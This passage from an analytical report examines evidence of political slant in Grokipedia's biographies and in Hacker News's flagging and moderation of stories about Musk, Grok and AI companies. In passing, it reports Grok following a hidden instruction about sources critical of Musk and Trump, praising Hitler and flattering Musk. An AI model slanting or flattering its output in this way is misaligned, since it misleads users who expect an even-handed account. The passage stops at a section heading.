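But their equation makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The constant of 0.067 means that a politician in the centre moves right, and the conservative at +0.5 moves almost four times as far as the liberal at −0.5. The researchers suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, it does this much more for Republicans than for Democrats. The ratings that Vlahos and colleagues collected also fit a lopsided pattern better, since an encyclopedia that flattered everyone equally would not favour the economic right. Their sample is mostly from other countries, so it offers only indirect support.

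### Races where Musk's committee spent money

Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia helps the candidates Musk backs. America PAC, his political committee, reported spending more than $270 million on the 2024 and 2026 elections. They compared the 27 Republicans in races where America PAC had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in races where it had spent nothing but other outside groups had spent at least $1 million.

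The biographies in the first group had shifted right by 0.172 and those in the second by 0.156. The difference of 0.016 could easily be due to chance, with a 95 percent interval from −0.039 to 0.072. Grokipedia didn't edit the first group's articles more often during the campaign either (22 percent, compared with 26 percent for the second group).

This check is decent evidence against large favours for particular candidates, but it covers too few politicians to rule out an extra shift about half the size of the one other Republicans get. It also compares Republicans only with other Republicans, so it couldn't detect an effort by Musk or his staff to make Grokipedia's biographies kinder to the whole party.

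### Wikipedia isn't the zero point

All these results measure how Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, which may itself be slanted. Yasseri (2025), in *Grokipedia*, agreed with Musk that Wikipedia is biased but expected the AI alternative to be no better. Vlahos and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Rozado that found a mild to moderate tendency in Wikipedia to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative sentiment. Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia, but they compared only six pairs of articles.

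If Wikipedia tilted every American politician's biography left by 0.067, Grokipedia's constant would correct that tilt, and a centrist's Grokipedia biography would read as neutral. A uniform tilt can't explain the steeper slope, however. An author who takes no side should sound much the same about a socialist and a libertarian, apart from describing what each believes. The slope might be steeper simply because Grokipedia spends more of its sentences on beliefs and fewer on schools and marriages. Comparing articles of similar length doesn't rule this out.

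The judges may be biased too. Comparing two articles about the same person removes some of that bias. If a judge adds 0.3 to every right-wing politician's rating on both sites, true ratings of 0.2 on Grokipedia and 0 on Wikipedia become 0.5 and 0.3, and the gap is still 0.2. But the comparison doesn't remove a bias about wording. A judge that treats "pro-life" as partisan and "supports abortion rights" as plain description will find more slant in articles that use more conservative vocabulary, as Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans do.

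The four judges may even share a bias of this kind, since all of them probably trained on Wikipedia and may have learned to treat its tone as neutral. Their instructions also defined neutrality as Wikipedia's policy does. Vlahos and colleagues removed this definition for 100 pairs and got the same rating 86 percent of the time, so it had little effect, but this test can't rule out a bias the models learned in training.

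Political DEBATE has a related problem. Burnham and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o relabel their documents and discarded those where the models disagreed with the human labels. They did this before setting aside documents for testing, so the classifier's published accuracy excludes cases where GPT's political judgments differ from people's. They checked 400 documents by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92.5 percent, but did not report whether GPT-4o's errors favoured one side.

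In their one check that uses no language model, Koch and Posztos counted phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress between 1995 and early 2017. They found that these phrases are more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, with no such increase for Democrats. However, a fair account of a conservative's views would also use some of these phrases.

Neither paper asked people to judge the articles. A follow-up study could ask Republicans and Democrats to rate matched sentences without knowing which encyclopedia they came from, and to say separately whether each one reports a position or endorses it. Those ratings wouldn't show whether xAI is responsible, because Koch and Posztos can't tell whether other language models would write biographies the same way. Researchers could start to test that by giving several models the same sources and asking each for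 a biography of DeWine.

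## Flagged stories about Elon Musk on Hacker News

In February 2025, the same month that users found Grok's hidden instruction about sources critical of Musk and Trump, Hacker News users also argued about Musk. He was then the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team Trump had set up to cut federal spending. Users submitted many stories about DOGE, and other users flagged most of them. Some people blamed Musk's supporters. The moderator Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang, answered them at length, so this case offers more to examine than most complaints about flagging.

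### How a story rises and falls

Votes, age and flags aren't the only things that decide a story's rank. Hacker News's FAQ also lists anti-abuse software, a detector for overheated discussions, weightings for particular accounts and websites, and moderators' decisions. It doesn't give the numbers, but an older version of the code is public. Ken Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, recorded the top 60 stories every minute for several days and found that the published formula mostly predicted their order:

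score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Age has the larger exponent, so every story eventually falls in the ranking. This older formula may differ from the one in use today. It had already changed once by the time Shirriff tested it. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) compares two releases of the code, and the earlier one had a smaller exponent for age (1.4) and no penalties.

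A penalty is a number below 1 that multiplies the score. Suppose a story has 41 votes after two hours. Then 40^0.8 is 19.1 and 4^1.8 is 12.1, which gives a score of 1.58. At one moment in Shirriff's data, that would have been enough for second place. Penalties change the picture quickly:

| Penalty | Score | What each vote is worth | Age at which the story would rank this low without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
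| None | 1.58 | 1 vote | 2 hours |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.32 votes | 4.7 hours |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.13 votes | 7.8 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.06 votes | 12.4 hours |

If the last of the 30 front-page stories has a score of 0.4 (an invented cutoff), the story stays on the front page under the mildest of these penalties, but a penalty of 0.2 moves it to the second page. It would need about 300 votes to hold its original position, and it is unlikely to get them there because fewer people look at the second page.

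Minutes after Shirriff's own article about Hacker News penalties reached the front page, a penalty of 0.2 knocked it off. It would otherwise have been in fifth place. He later learned that software for detecting organised voting had flagged it by mistake. An observer could reasonably, but wrongly, have suspected that somebody at the site disliked the article.

Penalties were also common, affecting on average about 20 percent of front-page stories and 38 percent of second-page stories. Shirriff could detect a penalty because the penalized story ranked lower than its votes and age implied, but he couldn't tell whether flags or a moderator had caused it.

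The detector for heated threads can lower the rank of a story that nobody has flagged. In 2013 it acted when a story had at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. The published code multiplied the score by (votes / comments)², though Shirriff suspected that the live site cubed the ratio. If the story with 41 votes had drawn 82 comments, the squared ratio would be 0.25 and the score would drop to 0.39, just below the invented cutoff. One real story fell from 17th place to outside the top 60 when it reached 40 comments. Political stories tend to start arguments, so they are more exposed to this penalty than programming tutorials. Under the 2013 rule, critics of Musk could help push a story down the rankings by commenting on it.

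Hacker News has also penalised a topic deliberately. In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency documents, any story with "NSA" in its title seemed to start with a penalty of 0.4. According to a reply in edwintorok's thread, the site was trying to keep copycat and follow-up stories from clogging the front page, and it turns off such special cases once the news dies down. A hidden penalty for Musk's name would therefore have been easy to add in 2025, but nobody in the dispute produced evidence of one, and users' flags are enough to explain what people saw.

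When dang described flagging in 2016, he didn't say how many flags it takes to kill a story. But because there is a threshold, a story that people have been flagging slowly for an hour can vanish in seconds. That could explain the sudden disappearance described in the *Ask HN* thread.

Vouching helps only once a story is dead. If flags have only pushed it down the page, it needs more upvotes or a moderator who turns off the flags. Moderators can also demote stories. *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship* (DeVault, 2017) quotes them as saying that they lower the rank of sensational or insubstantial posts, which typically stay on the front page. They also say they bury duplicates and kill spam, but rarely bury or kill anything else. In the code Shirriff examined, burying a story multiplied its score by 0.001.

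### Most discussed and mostly flagged

In February 2025, dang answered a complaint that apparent Musk supporters were systematically flagging every new discussion that mentioned him, and that this was censorship. He agreed that users were flagging these discussions, but wrote that moderators had turned off the flags on "quite a few of them", enough to make this by far the most-discussed topic on the site. In another comment that month, he said that most submissions on the topic were getting flagged.

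These statements are compatible. Suppose users submit 200 stories on one topic in a month and flags sink 177 of them. The flagging rate is almost 90 percent, yet the remaining 23 busy threads may be more than any other topic gets. The 200 is hypothetical, but dang listed 23 recent threads, with just over 13,000 comments in total, to show how much discussion had taken place.

The list covers more than Musk. Many of the threads are about other changes under the new administration, such as a freeze on travel at the National Institutes of Health and the disappearance of public health data. The seven threads with Musk or DOGE in the title contain about half of the comments. A single thread about DOGE's young engineers has almost 3,000 comments, more than a fifth of the total. Some of the other threads concern DOGE's work without naming it. The list is good evidence that users argued about the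 subject at length, but it doesn't show how a typical story about Musk fared.

The user slg objected that dang might be too close to the site to see it as an ordinary reader does. slg wrote that people clearly wanted to discuss these stories, but that the stories rarely stayed on the front page. slg called conversations that people see only if they search for them "the equivalent of shadowbanning", which means hiding a user's posts from others without telling that user.

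"I think you're right," dang replied, "but it's not clear to me what we could do differently". He added that most people, himself included, don't see most of what gets posted. Later in the exchange, he said that some of the listed threads had fallen off the front page quickly, while others had stayed for 7, 9, 22 and 26 hours.

This is a substantial concession, because comments are a poor measure of visibility. People who have joined a thread can keep arguing there long after it leaves the front page. The longer-lasting threads do show that slg's description didn't fit every discussion. Readers could have judged how well it fitted the rest if dang had given the front-page hours for all 23 threads and for the flagged stories.

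Another user, stubish, complained that Musk had disappeared from the front page except in stories that dang had personally rescued, and that dang couldn't do this around the clock. Over one weekend, while news was breaking about DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment system, stubish had seemed to see nothing about it on the front page. "I agree, it's a weakness," dang answered. When someone else asked why he had let flags repeatedly kill an article about a venture capital firm's controversial hire, he replied that he hadn't seen it and had been mostly offline the day before. In April 2025, dang introduced Tom Howard as a second public moderator in a *Tell HN* post. More moderators can cover more hours, but a story still has to wait until one of them notices it.

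When dang asked which stories should have had a major discussion but didn't, stubish couldn't name one. Users had discussed the Treasury payments after all, in a thread with 654 comments. This supports dang's view that the site covered the main events, but it doesn't fully address the complaint, because a discussion is less useful if readers find it days later than if they find it while the news is fresh.

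Articles with "Musk" or "DOGE" in the headline got flagged within minutes, stubish wrote, while the same article might last several hours if someone had removed the name from the headline. Perhaps people flagged these articles as soon as they saw the name. But stubish also suggested that an article without a famous name in its headline gets less attention of any kind.

The number of flagged stories also overstates how much news disappeared. One participant thought people were reposting articles about Musk in response to the flags, and dang confirmed that this sometimes happens. Each removal can lead to another submission, which someone flags as a repeat. Ten flagged stories may all report one piece of news that users had already discussed.

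One critic, the user leanstartupnoob, argued that the dismantling of government mattered far more than the historical curiosities on the front page, and that Hacker News should take a stand against authoritarianism. dang agreed that it was more important, but replied that ranking stories by importance would make Hacker News a current-affairs site, whereas it exists for intellectual curiosity. He also said that most of the community didn't want the topic to take over the front page. He gave no figures, although the site's records of votes and flags might have provided some.

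Defending the flags on one political story in early 2025, dang also argued that the poor discussion beneath it showed why users had been right to flag it. This argument is somewhat circular because, as stubish pointed out, flagged stories often don't last beyond the first 15 minutes of angry comments, so a thoughtful discussion has little time to develop. A fairer comparison would use the political threads that moderators rescued early. The most recent of the big threads were "truly terrible" by dang's account, which suggests that more time doesn't reliably help.

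### The coalition of flaggers

dang attributes the flagging to the coalition mentioned earlier, in which users who want less politics flag the same stories as the partisans do. The critics would be right to speak of suppression if Musk's supporters were responsible for the flags. In his fullest explanation, in December 2025, dang wrote that the accounts involved are almost always well established, so he wasn't too worried about fake accounts or paid campaigners.

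He also said that an account abuses flags if it flags only political stories and its flags always favour the same political position. Moderators usually take away such an account's right to flag. In 2016, dang had described a broader offence, "frivolous flagging", which included flagging a clearly on-topic story merely out of dislike.

For dang, though, the motives of flaggers are secondary. He wrote that the site wants users to flag most political stories, and compared it to a toy shop, which isn't suppressing food by declining to stock it, even though food is more important than toys. Moderators turn off the flags when they notice a political story that deserves a place. Such a story should contain significant new information, appeal to intellectual curiosity and have a chance of substantive discussion, and there shouldn't have been too many political stories lately.

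The policy is coherent, and by the site's own standards a high flagging rate for political stories isn't a malfunction. But a rule about topics can still affect criticism and praise unequally. Suppose most critical stories about Musk in a given month are about his work in government, while most favourable ones are about rockets. Users who flag all political stories and nothing else will remove most of the criticism and leave most of the praise, even if they don't care about Musk. Someone who reads only the front page will then get a flattering picture of him. A fair test would therefore compare critical and favourable stories on the same subject, either his politics or his rockets.

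The explanation also gives partisans more influence than it first seems to. In February 2025, dang wrote that neither the people who opposed a story's politics nor those who wanted less politics would have "enough oomph" to keep killing a major topic on their own. If that was right, some of the stories about Musk would have stayed up without the partisans' flags, so he can't dismiss those flags as harmless. Some would also have stayed up without the flags from people who wanted less politics, so neither group was solely responsible.

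The explanation also doesn't establish which side the partisans were on. The participant who made the original complaint blamed Musk's supporters, while another in the thread guessed that at least three-quarters of the users who cared a lot about these topics leaned left. Neither had any data. Even if most politically engaged users on a forum dislike Musk, flags could still bury stories critical of him, because each flag counts against a story regardless of its upvotes, and Hacker News has never said how many upvotes outweigh a flag.

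### Six political flaggers in January 2026

In January 2026, dang checked the coalition explanation by looking at every account that had flagged one political thread. He found about half a dozen that seemed to flag only for political reasons, which he called a small fraction of the total. He posted examples of other stories that the remaining accounts had flagged.

His comment refers only to "the current thread", which remains unidentified, and there is no sign that it was about Musk. Hacker News numbers its posts in order, and the newest stories in his list have slightly higher numbers than one from 24 January, which suggests that he did the check around 25 or 26 January or soon afterwards. One candidate is *ICE using Palantir tool that feeds on Medicaid data* (2026), a 25 January discussion about immigration officers' use of health insurance records, in which a user asked whether dang had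 manually removed the flags. But nothing links his comment to that discussion, and users had flagged a similar story the day before.

The list contains 56 stories, and few have anything to do with party politics. It includes a guide to werewolf romance novels, an introduction to database indexes, and an article about the "smiley" sheep of England's Lake District. A network of political operatives would be unlikely to produce such a list. It also includes reports of a massacre in Iran and of the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, so these users flag political news of several kinds.

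It is much weaker evidence about individual accounts. The stories go back to 2020, which would make sense if dang took one example from each account and some accounts rarely flag anything. In that case there were about 62 flaggers, and six would be roughly 10 percent. This is a guess, since he didn't give the total or explain how he chose the examples. If someone's most recent other flag was on an article about an Austrian village five years earlier, it tells us very little about why they flagged a political story in 2026.

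Even a small fraction of political flags can decide whether a story is killed. With 62 flags, six of them political, the story would still have died without those six if the threshold were 50, but would have survived if it were 60. The total may well be close to the real threshold, because most readers can't see a story once flags kill it, so few people add more. But if a moderator turns off a story's flags, it stays visible and can keep collecting them. dang didn't say whether this story was killed or had its flags turned off, so it's impossible to tell from his figures whether the six mattered.

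The timing of flags could also matter. A few early flags can push a story down before it has attracted many votes, so fewer people see it and upvote it. Six flags in the first ten minutes might hurt a story more than 20 flags after three hours near the top. The check covered the number of flaggers but not the timing of their flags.

The January result is also hard to reconcile with what dang had said the previous February. If political flaggers are only a tenth of the total, the other group probably can kill most stories by itself. Both statements could be true if this thread was unusual or if its flags barely reached the threshold. Otherwise one of them is wrong, and the January statement has better evidence because it is based on a count.

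The number of partisans he found also depends on his definition of abuse, which is easy to fall outside. Someone who flags 40 stories critical of Musk and one advertisement doesn't "only ever" flag political stories, and so doesn't count. This can happen without any intent to avoid detection, since regular users come across spam and flag it, whatever their politics.

The definition can also include people who aren't partisan. Suppose 90 percent of political stories in some month criticise the administration, and a user who dislikes all politics flags ten of them at random. There is about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that all ten are critical, in which case the user's record would look entirely one-sided.

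A better measure would compare the stories each user flagged with the stories they could have flagged. If 90 percent of the political stories a user saw were critical and 90 percent of their political flags were on critical stories, their flags show no preference, however many there are. If they saw equal numbers of critical and favourable stories and flagged only the critical ones, their flags do show a preference, even if they also flag a lot of spam. Hacker News might have to estimate what each user saw, but it could at least use the stories on the front page when the user was active.

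The site could go further and rerun its rankings without the flags of accounts that show a strong preference. Stories that stayed on the front page only in the rerun would be the ones that partisans had removed. The result would be approximate, because stories that stay up longer also attract more votes and flags from everyone else, but it would address the users' complaint more directly than counting flaggers does.

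For now, only the moderators can do any of this. Like the chatbot developers who grade their own models for bias, dang was checking a system he is responsible for, using his own definition. He deserves credit for checking by hand and publishing examples, which many sites wouldn't do. But readers can't repeat the check, and one thread is a small sample. "Ultimately we have to trust you, dang," one user replied. A year earlier, another user had asked how readers could trust the moderators to be unbiased, given the politics of some people around Y Combinator. Dang answered, "I don't know that you can." He said he couldn't claim to be free of bias, only that the moderators work hard not to be swayed by it.

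### Whether to publish the flags

During the dispute in February 2025, a user asked why dang didn't show who was flagging. In reply, dang called votes and flags "intimate data" and said most users would consider publishing them a betrayal. He also expected publication to cause more conflict and stop people from expressing their preferences freely.

The risk of retaliation is a strong argument against publishing the names of users who flag political stories. People could harass them, and an employee of one of Musk's companies might hesitate to flag an article that praised him. The users who kept flagging would probably be those who cared least about the consequences, which could make the flags more partisan.

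It doesn't apply to totals, however, and a user called fragmede proposed publishing some of those:

- the number of flags on each post
- how many came from old accounts or accounts with high karma
- whether moderators had turned the flags off.

fragmede also suggested that a dead story could link to the active discussion on the same topic, and that users could have a separate way to mark duplicates. These two ideas are modest but useful. Someone who finds a flagged story about Musk would see at once that the conversation was going on elsewhere, or that it wasn't.

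dang doubted that any of this would help. He expected people to fit new figures to what they already believed, and he was suspicious of technical solutions to what he saw as an emotional problem. He was also wary of changes that are hard to reverse. "I could be wrong about this," he added.

He is probably right that a bare count would start new arguments. A story with 30 flags looks like the target of a campaign to readers who don't know that the advertisement beside it had 40. But people already argue from screenshots and memory, which are worse evidence. The total for each story would also let outsiders estimate the threshold, which they most need to judge whether six flags can matter. However, it would also show anyone who wanted to kill a story how many accounts to recruit. Publishing the totals a few months late, grouped by topic, would reveal less about individual stories and still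 allow a comparison between critical and favourable ones.

Hacker News has ended an experiment before, which makes reversibility less of a worry. Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News* describes a brief experiment in which the software killed comments with enough downvotes. Many users objected. The same update announced that the site had begun to mark posts killed by user flags, so it has already made flagging more transparent once. If the site published monthly totals for a trial period, it could easily stop, although it couldn't take back figures it had already released.

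Hacker News may first make a different change and ask people why they flag a post. In July 2026, in a discussion about AI-written articles, dang said he thought the site would "(finally)" do this, with options including spam, off-topic, mean and AI-generated. The discussion wasn't about Musk or politics, but the extra step would affect political stories too.

A second step for flagging stories could reduce careless flags by making flagging slower. Hacker News already makes users open a comment's own page before they can flag it, which dang described in 2016 as a speed bump against impulsive flags. Stories have had no such obstacle, so someone can flag one from the front page after reading only the headline. If stubish was right that people flagged stories as soon as they saw Musk's name, a second step might deter some of them.

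The reasons themselves would reveal less about motives. A Musk supporter who wants to bury a critical story can choose "off-topic", just as someone tired of politics would, and the site's guidelines will often support that choice. If "duplicate" were also an option, moderators could separate flags on old news from flags on new criticism. The reasons would be most informative when compared across stories. If the same accounts flagged critical stories about Musk's political work as off-topic but left favourable ones alone, their stated reason would be hard to believe.

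## Criticism of Grok and other AI developers on Hacker News

Users who flag a story about Musk's work in government can argue that Hacker News isn't a politics site. That argument is weaker for a story about Grok malfunctioning, since AI software is one of the forum's main subjects. If flags removed such stories, that would be stronger evidence of suppression.

Some users believe that flagging hides criticism of AI developers. In an *Ask HN* thread from July 2025, the month of Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, one user complained that many articles critical of the Trump administration or of people like Musk were flagged in under an hour, even when they were about technology. In the January 2026 thread *Stories removed from the Hacker News Front Page, updated in real time* (akyuu, 2026), the user fzeroracer recalled huge threads praising Musk years ago. Fzeroracer wrote that now that most of the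 talk about Musk is negative, people treat any discussion of him or Grok as political and flag it.

The flags could be a reaction to the criticism. But Musk also went into politics in the meantime, which gave users a reason to flag stories about him even if the coverage had stayed favourable. Checking whether users flag favourable stories about Grok today would help separate the two explanations.

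### Threads on the three Grok incidents

| Incident | Article | Points | Visible comments | Fate of the submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, "white genocide" replies | Ars Technica | 224 | More than 50 | No sign of a flag |
| July 2025, praise of Hitler | Politico | 31 | 21 | No sign of a flag |
| November 2025, flattery of Musk | The Verge | 37 | 12 | No sign of a flag |
| November 2025, flattery of Musk | 404 Media | Unknown | Unknown | Several copies killed, one later restored |

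The numbers come from frontpage, an unofficial reader for Hacker News that still listed the first three threads months later. Hacker News's public feed omits dead and flagged posts, so those threads were probably not marked as either when frontpage collected them. Frontpage would not show flags that only lowered a story's rank or that moderators had already cancelled.

An early copy of *Why Grok Fell in Love with Hitler*, the discussion that vintagedave started, shows the Politico thread with 22 points after four hours. The thread gained only nine more. This could happen without a hidden penalty, because under the formula Shirriff tested, a four-hour-old story with 22 points scores less than a third as high as a two-hour-old story with 41 points.

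The November submissions come closest to a natural experiment because two outlets covered the same behaviour. In the Verge thread, which frontpage also carries, the user minimaxir wrote that four people had submitted 404 Media's version, but that Hacker News hides links to that site because readers kept complaining about its paywall. Another user thought the software had killed the copies because there were so many. minimaxir replied that repeated submission doesn't kill a post, and that someone had since vouched for the first copy.

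If minimaxir is right, the software killed the 404 Media links because of their domain, not their criticism. The Verge's article was just as unflattering to Grok and stayed up. Banning an outlet can still reduce criticism if that outlet publishes a lot of it. Such a ban is also hard for users to notice, and one participant saw no good reason to hide the rejection from the person who submitted the link.

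Criticism also remained visible in the comments. Participants in the May thread discussed whether Meta and Google might slant their products more subtly than xAI had. One user complained about downvotes, but that user had sarcastically called Musk a "weirdo", and people may have downvoted the insult rather than the criticism.

These four submissions are not a representative sample. Threads with hundreds of points are the easiest to find, and the table would miss a killed story that nobody mentioned elsewhere. The examples rule out a blanket ban on criticising Grok, but they can't show whether critical stories disappear more often than favourable ones. The same limit applies to the most successful example, which is about Musk's social network rather than his chatbot. On 11 April 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's announcement that it was leaving X topped the list kept by Hacker News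 Reader (2026), with 1,412 points and 1,277 comments.

### Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI

Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, invests in AI start-ups. Its offshoot YC Research provided early funding for OpenAI in 2016, when Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was running Y Combinator. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, reports that Y Combinator owns about 0.6 percent of OpenAI, citing an unnamed person who knows several of OpenAI's investors. A stake of that size was worth about $5.1 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion at the time.

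Gruber's complaint was that The New Yorker didn't mention Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI when it quoted Paul Graham, a Y Combinator co-founder, on whether Altman could be trusted. The stake also gives Y Combinator a reason to want less criticism of OpenAI on its forum.

The stake in OpenAI gives no obvious reason to protect Grok. xAI competes with OpenAI, so a story that makes Grok look bad might even help the investment. If money influenced moderation, criticism of OpenAI and of start-ups that Y Combinator has funded should fare worse than criticism of xAI or Google. If criticism of every AI developer fared equally badly, the stake would be a poor explanation for that pattern.

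### "Less, not more"

The moderators handle such conflicts of interest by moderating "less, not more" when a story involves Y Combinator or a start-up it has funded. dang calls this the first rule of moderating Hacker News and says Graham taught it to him on his first morning. They still moderate these stories to some extent, because he thinks not doing so at all would leave too big a loophole.

A 2024 dispute shows how the rule works. PearAI, a code editor funded by Y Combinator, turned out to be a copy of Continue, an open-source project that Y Combinator had also funded. During the dispute, a blog post titled "Y Combinator Traded Prestige for Growth" reached the top of Hacker News and then fell. According to an article about the dispute, the site seemed to have pushed the post down manually. Users argued about this in olalonde's thread, *The AI startup drama that's damaging Y Combinator's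 reputation*.

Dang confirmed that the moderators had lowered the post. It went from first place to 15th and spent five hours on the front page. He said they would normally have pushed such an opinion piece off the front page, to "(say) #55", but had held back because this one was about Y Combinator.

The user snakeyjake found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the front page. Eight of the top ten stories had been there longer than the critical post, despite having far fewer votes and comments. A link to a short Wikipedia article about salt water dimmers, an obsolete kind of stage lighting control, had stayed there for hours with 13 votes. dang considered this normal for a curated site. Without constant demotions, he wrote, Hacker News would be "all drama, all the time".

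He also argued that one could say the moderators lowered the post compared with where its votes would have put it, or raised it compared with how they usually treat such articles. That is a fair point, but readers can check only the first comparison, because they can see the votes. The 55th place was dang's illustration of what would have happened to a similar post about someone else. A better check would be to see how long posts with about as many votes that attacked other investment firms stayed on the front page.

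The rule has also become less favorable to critics. In 2023 dang explained that users were tired of people treating Hacker News as a last resort for customer support. Moderators had therefore begun to downrank complaints about companies more heavily, including those funded by Y Combinator, though complaints about Y Combinator companies were still downranked less than others. A complaint about an AI start-up's billing could therefore rank lower than it would have a year earlier, even if moderators followed the rule.

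One participant in olalonde's thread pointed out that dang works for Y Combinator and has every reason to protect it. Although dang agreed that he has this duty, he wrote that Hacker News is valuable to the company because its users trust it, and that risking that trust to hide one story would be "a super dumb tradeoff". This is a sensible account of Y Combinator's interests, but the risk of losing trust is a stronger deterrent when users can detect interference. Moving a story down a few places would lose little trust if nobody could detect it.

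### Sudden drops and the log of removals

In December 2025, a blogger described two cases in which their own articles fell in Hacker News's rankings (Marius, *The Mysterious Forces Steering Views on Hacker News*, 2025) and concluded that moderators seem to limit the reach of posts critical of Y Combinator's friends.

The first post, which criticised a product made by the messaging company Element, dropped from near the top of Hacker News to the fourth page within minutes. Element's chief executive denied that Y Combinator or any intermediary had invested in the company. Marius answered that Protocol Labs, the lead investor in one of Element's funding rounds, had started out in Y Combinator's 2014 programme. Y Combinator has funded thousands of start-ups, so links this indirect must connect it to much of the technology industry, and it isn't surprising to find one after a post drops.

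A simpler explanation is that the software that detects heated discussions could have lowered the Element post without a moderator. In a Hacker News thread about the blogger's account, carried by frontpage, one user noticed that a single person had written 29 of the post's 145 comments, mostly to tell others they were wrong. Checking this explanation would require the number of votes when the post dropped, because the 2013 version of the software's rule compared comments with votes.

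That explanation doesn't cover the second post, which scrutinised a project by a prominent technology figure. It had reached the top five with more than 40 votes when a "flagged" label appeared and its traffic stopped. Its votes still rose from about 50 to over 100. The label disappeared several hours later, but the post never returned to the front page.

Marius believes Hacker News stopped the post at just the right moment. Ordinary flags that a moderator later cancelled could have produced the same sequence of events and the same graph of visitors to the blog.

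The delay hurt the story in both versions. To illustrate with invented hours, Shirriff's formula gives a one-hour-old story with 50 votes a score of about 3.1. If a moderator restores it when it is six hours old and has 100 votes, it scores about 0.9. A flag can therefore keep most readers from seeing a story even if moderators later judge the flag unfair.

A GitHub log by the user vitoplantamura automatically collects cases like these. It lists stories in real time as they are removed from the front page, so it catches some that a later search would miss. But an outside program can record only that a story vanished, not whether flags, software or a moderator caused it. The log's description, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, now includes a reference to dang's objection to its "core assumption" and a warning to check whether each story is a duplicate. According to one user's summary in the January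 2026 discussion of the log (early copy on frontpage), dang's objection is that drops come from users' flags and the detector for heated threads.

The log also can't be used to calculate a removal rate, because it leaves out the stories that stayed. Suppose 40 of 100 removed stories criticised AI developers. That share would be alarming if such stories made up 10 percent of the front page, but unremarkable if they made up 40 percent. The log also omits stories that users flag before they reach the front page.

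Users may also be removing AI stories because there are so many of them. In the thread that akyuu started, one participant who actively uses AI tools was tired of seeing AI attached to everything, "including monitors". Another was bored with the same opinions for and against AI. If many flaggers feel this way, the log will contain plenty of both criticism and praise of AI developers.

### What 32,000 posts can show about criticism

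Philipp Dubach's *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform* covers a much larger dataset of about 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments. Sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive or negative, rated nearly 65 percent as negative. Negative posts averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts.

Dubach describes this as a 27 percent advantage, but the comparison is with an average that already includes the negative posts. If they make up 65 percent of the total, the remaining posts must average

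(28 − 0.65 × 35.6) / 0.35 ≈ 13.9 points

If both of Dubach's figures describe the same posts, negative posts get about two and a half times as many points as the rest.

Negative posts on Hacker News have more points than other posts, which is good evidence against the idea that the site buries criticism in general. Dubach's "negative" category includes scepticism about announcements, complaints about industry practices and frustration with software tools, and most of it is substantive criticism rather than abuse.

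But the result is weak evidence about how criticism of AI companies scores, because those posts could score poorly without changing the average much. If 2 percent of the negative posts criticised AI developers and averaged only 10 points, the other negative posts would need to average just 36.1 for the overall average to be 35.6.

The classifiers could also be wrong. Dubach says his main one may lean towards "negative", though five others also found more negative than positive text. All six can make the same mistake, such as labelling "How to kill a crashed process" as a complaint. Random errors mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller than it is. Errors tied to a topic are more misleading. If the classifiers label every report of a security flaw as negative and readers like those reports, negative posts will look popular even if readers are indifferent to criticism.

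A further problem is *survivorship*, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain. A collection built from the public feed would lack the dead and flagged posts, which matter most here. This invented example shows how much difference that could make:

| | Critical posts | Favourable posts |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Killed, with 5 points on average | 300 | 50 |
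| Average points of the survivors | 36 | 28 |
| Average points of all submissions | 26.7 | 26.9 |

Flags remove six times as many critical posts, but critical posts still look more popular in the data because the weaker ones are gone. Dubach also acknowledges not knowing whether a negative tone attracts attention or whether controversial subjects attract both negativity and attention.

### The complaint that Hacker News is hostile to AI

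Other users think the forum has the opposite bias. In June 2026, a user who had seen posts about AI writing bad code almost every day for six months asked why the forum was so "anti-AI". According to The Context's summary of the discussion, *Why Hacker News Is So Anti-AI*, few of the critics denied that the models are useful. They complained about having to maintain other people's careless AI-written code, and about companies that measure productivity in lines of code. One of their examples was a claim by the head of Y Combinator, which owns the forum, that he ships 37,000 lines of AI-written code a day.

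Seven months earlier, another user had started an *Ask HN* thread asking why Reddit was so hostile to AI when Hacker News was more receptive. People who read different threads can easily form such different impressions. One participant in the June discussion warned against judging the whole site from ten comments in a thread of 500. If opinion is evenly split, ten randomly chosen comments will include seven or more critical ones about 17 percent of the time. Participants' guesses ranged from an even split to 70 percent against AI, and ten comments are too few to distinguish between those. Readers also don't see a random sample, because the site shows some comments first.

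In June 2026 dang gave a long reply to johnfn, a user who found the site hostile to AI. johnfn took dang's argument to depend on people being more likely to notice attacks on things they support. johnfn agreed that this happens but felt that the division over AI was different in kind from earlier ones. Selective attention can explain why both camps feel outnumbered, but it doesn't prove that voters treat them equally.

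In *AI Paranoia*, the blogger jernesto suspects that some of the enthusiasm for AI on Hacker News is automated. He read almost 600 comments there on an essay of his that had gone viral. He thought AI had written 10 to 30 percent of them, and found it suspicious how many made the same point, that AI is just a tool that empowers people. He had four friends with different views of AI rate how likely each comment was to be machine-written, and also ran the comments through three language models.

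He expected a campaign to make suspected AI comments at least five times as common in the optimistic camp. He found them about twice as common, called the result inconclusive and decided he had been paranoid. He didn't publish the data. A twofold difference could also arise without a campaign, because people who like AI are probably more willing to let it write or polish their comments. Even proof of automated praise would not show that anyone was hiding criticism, unless the same accounts were also voting and flagging.

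### A study that could settle the question

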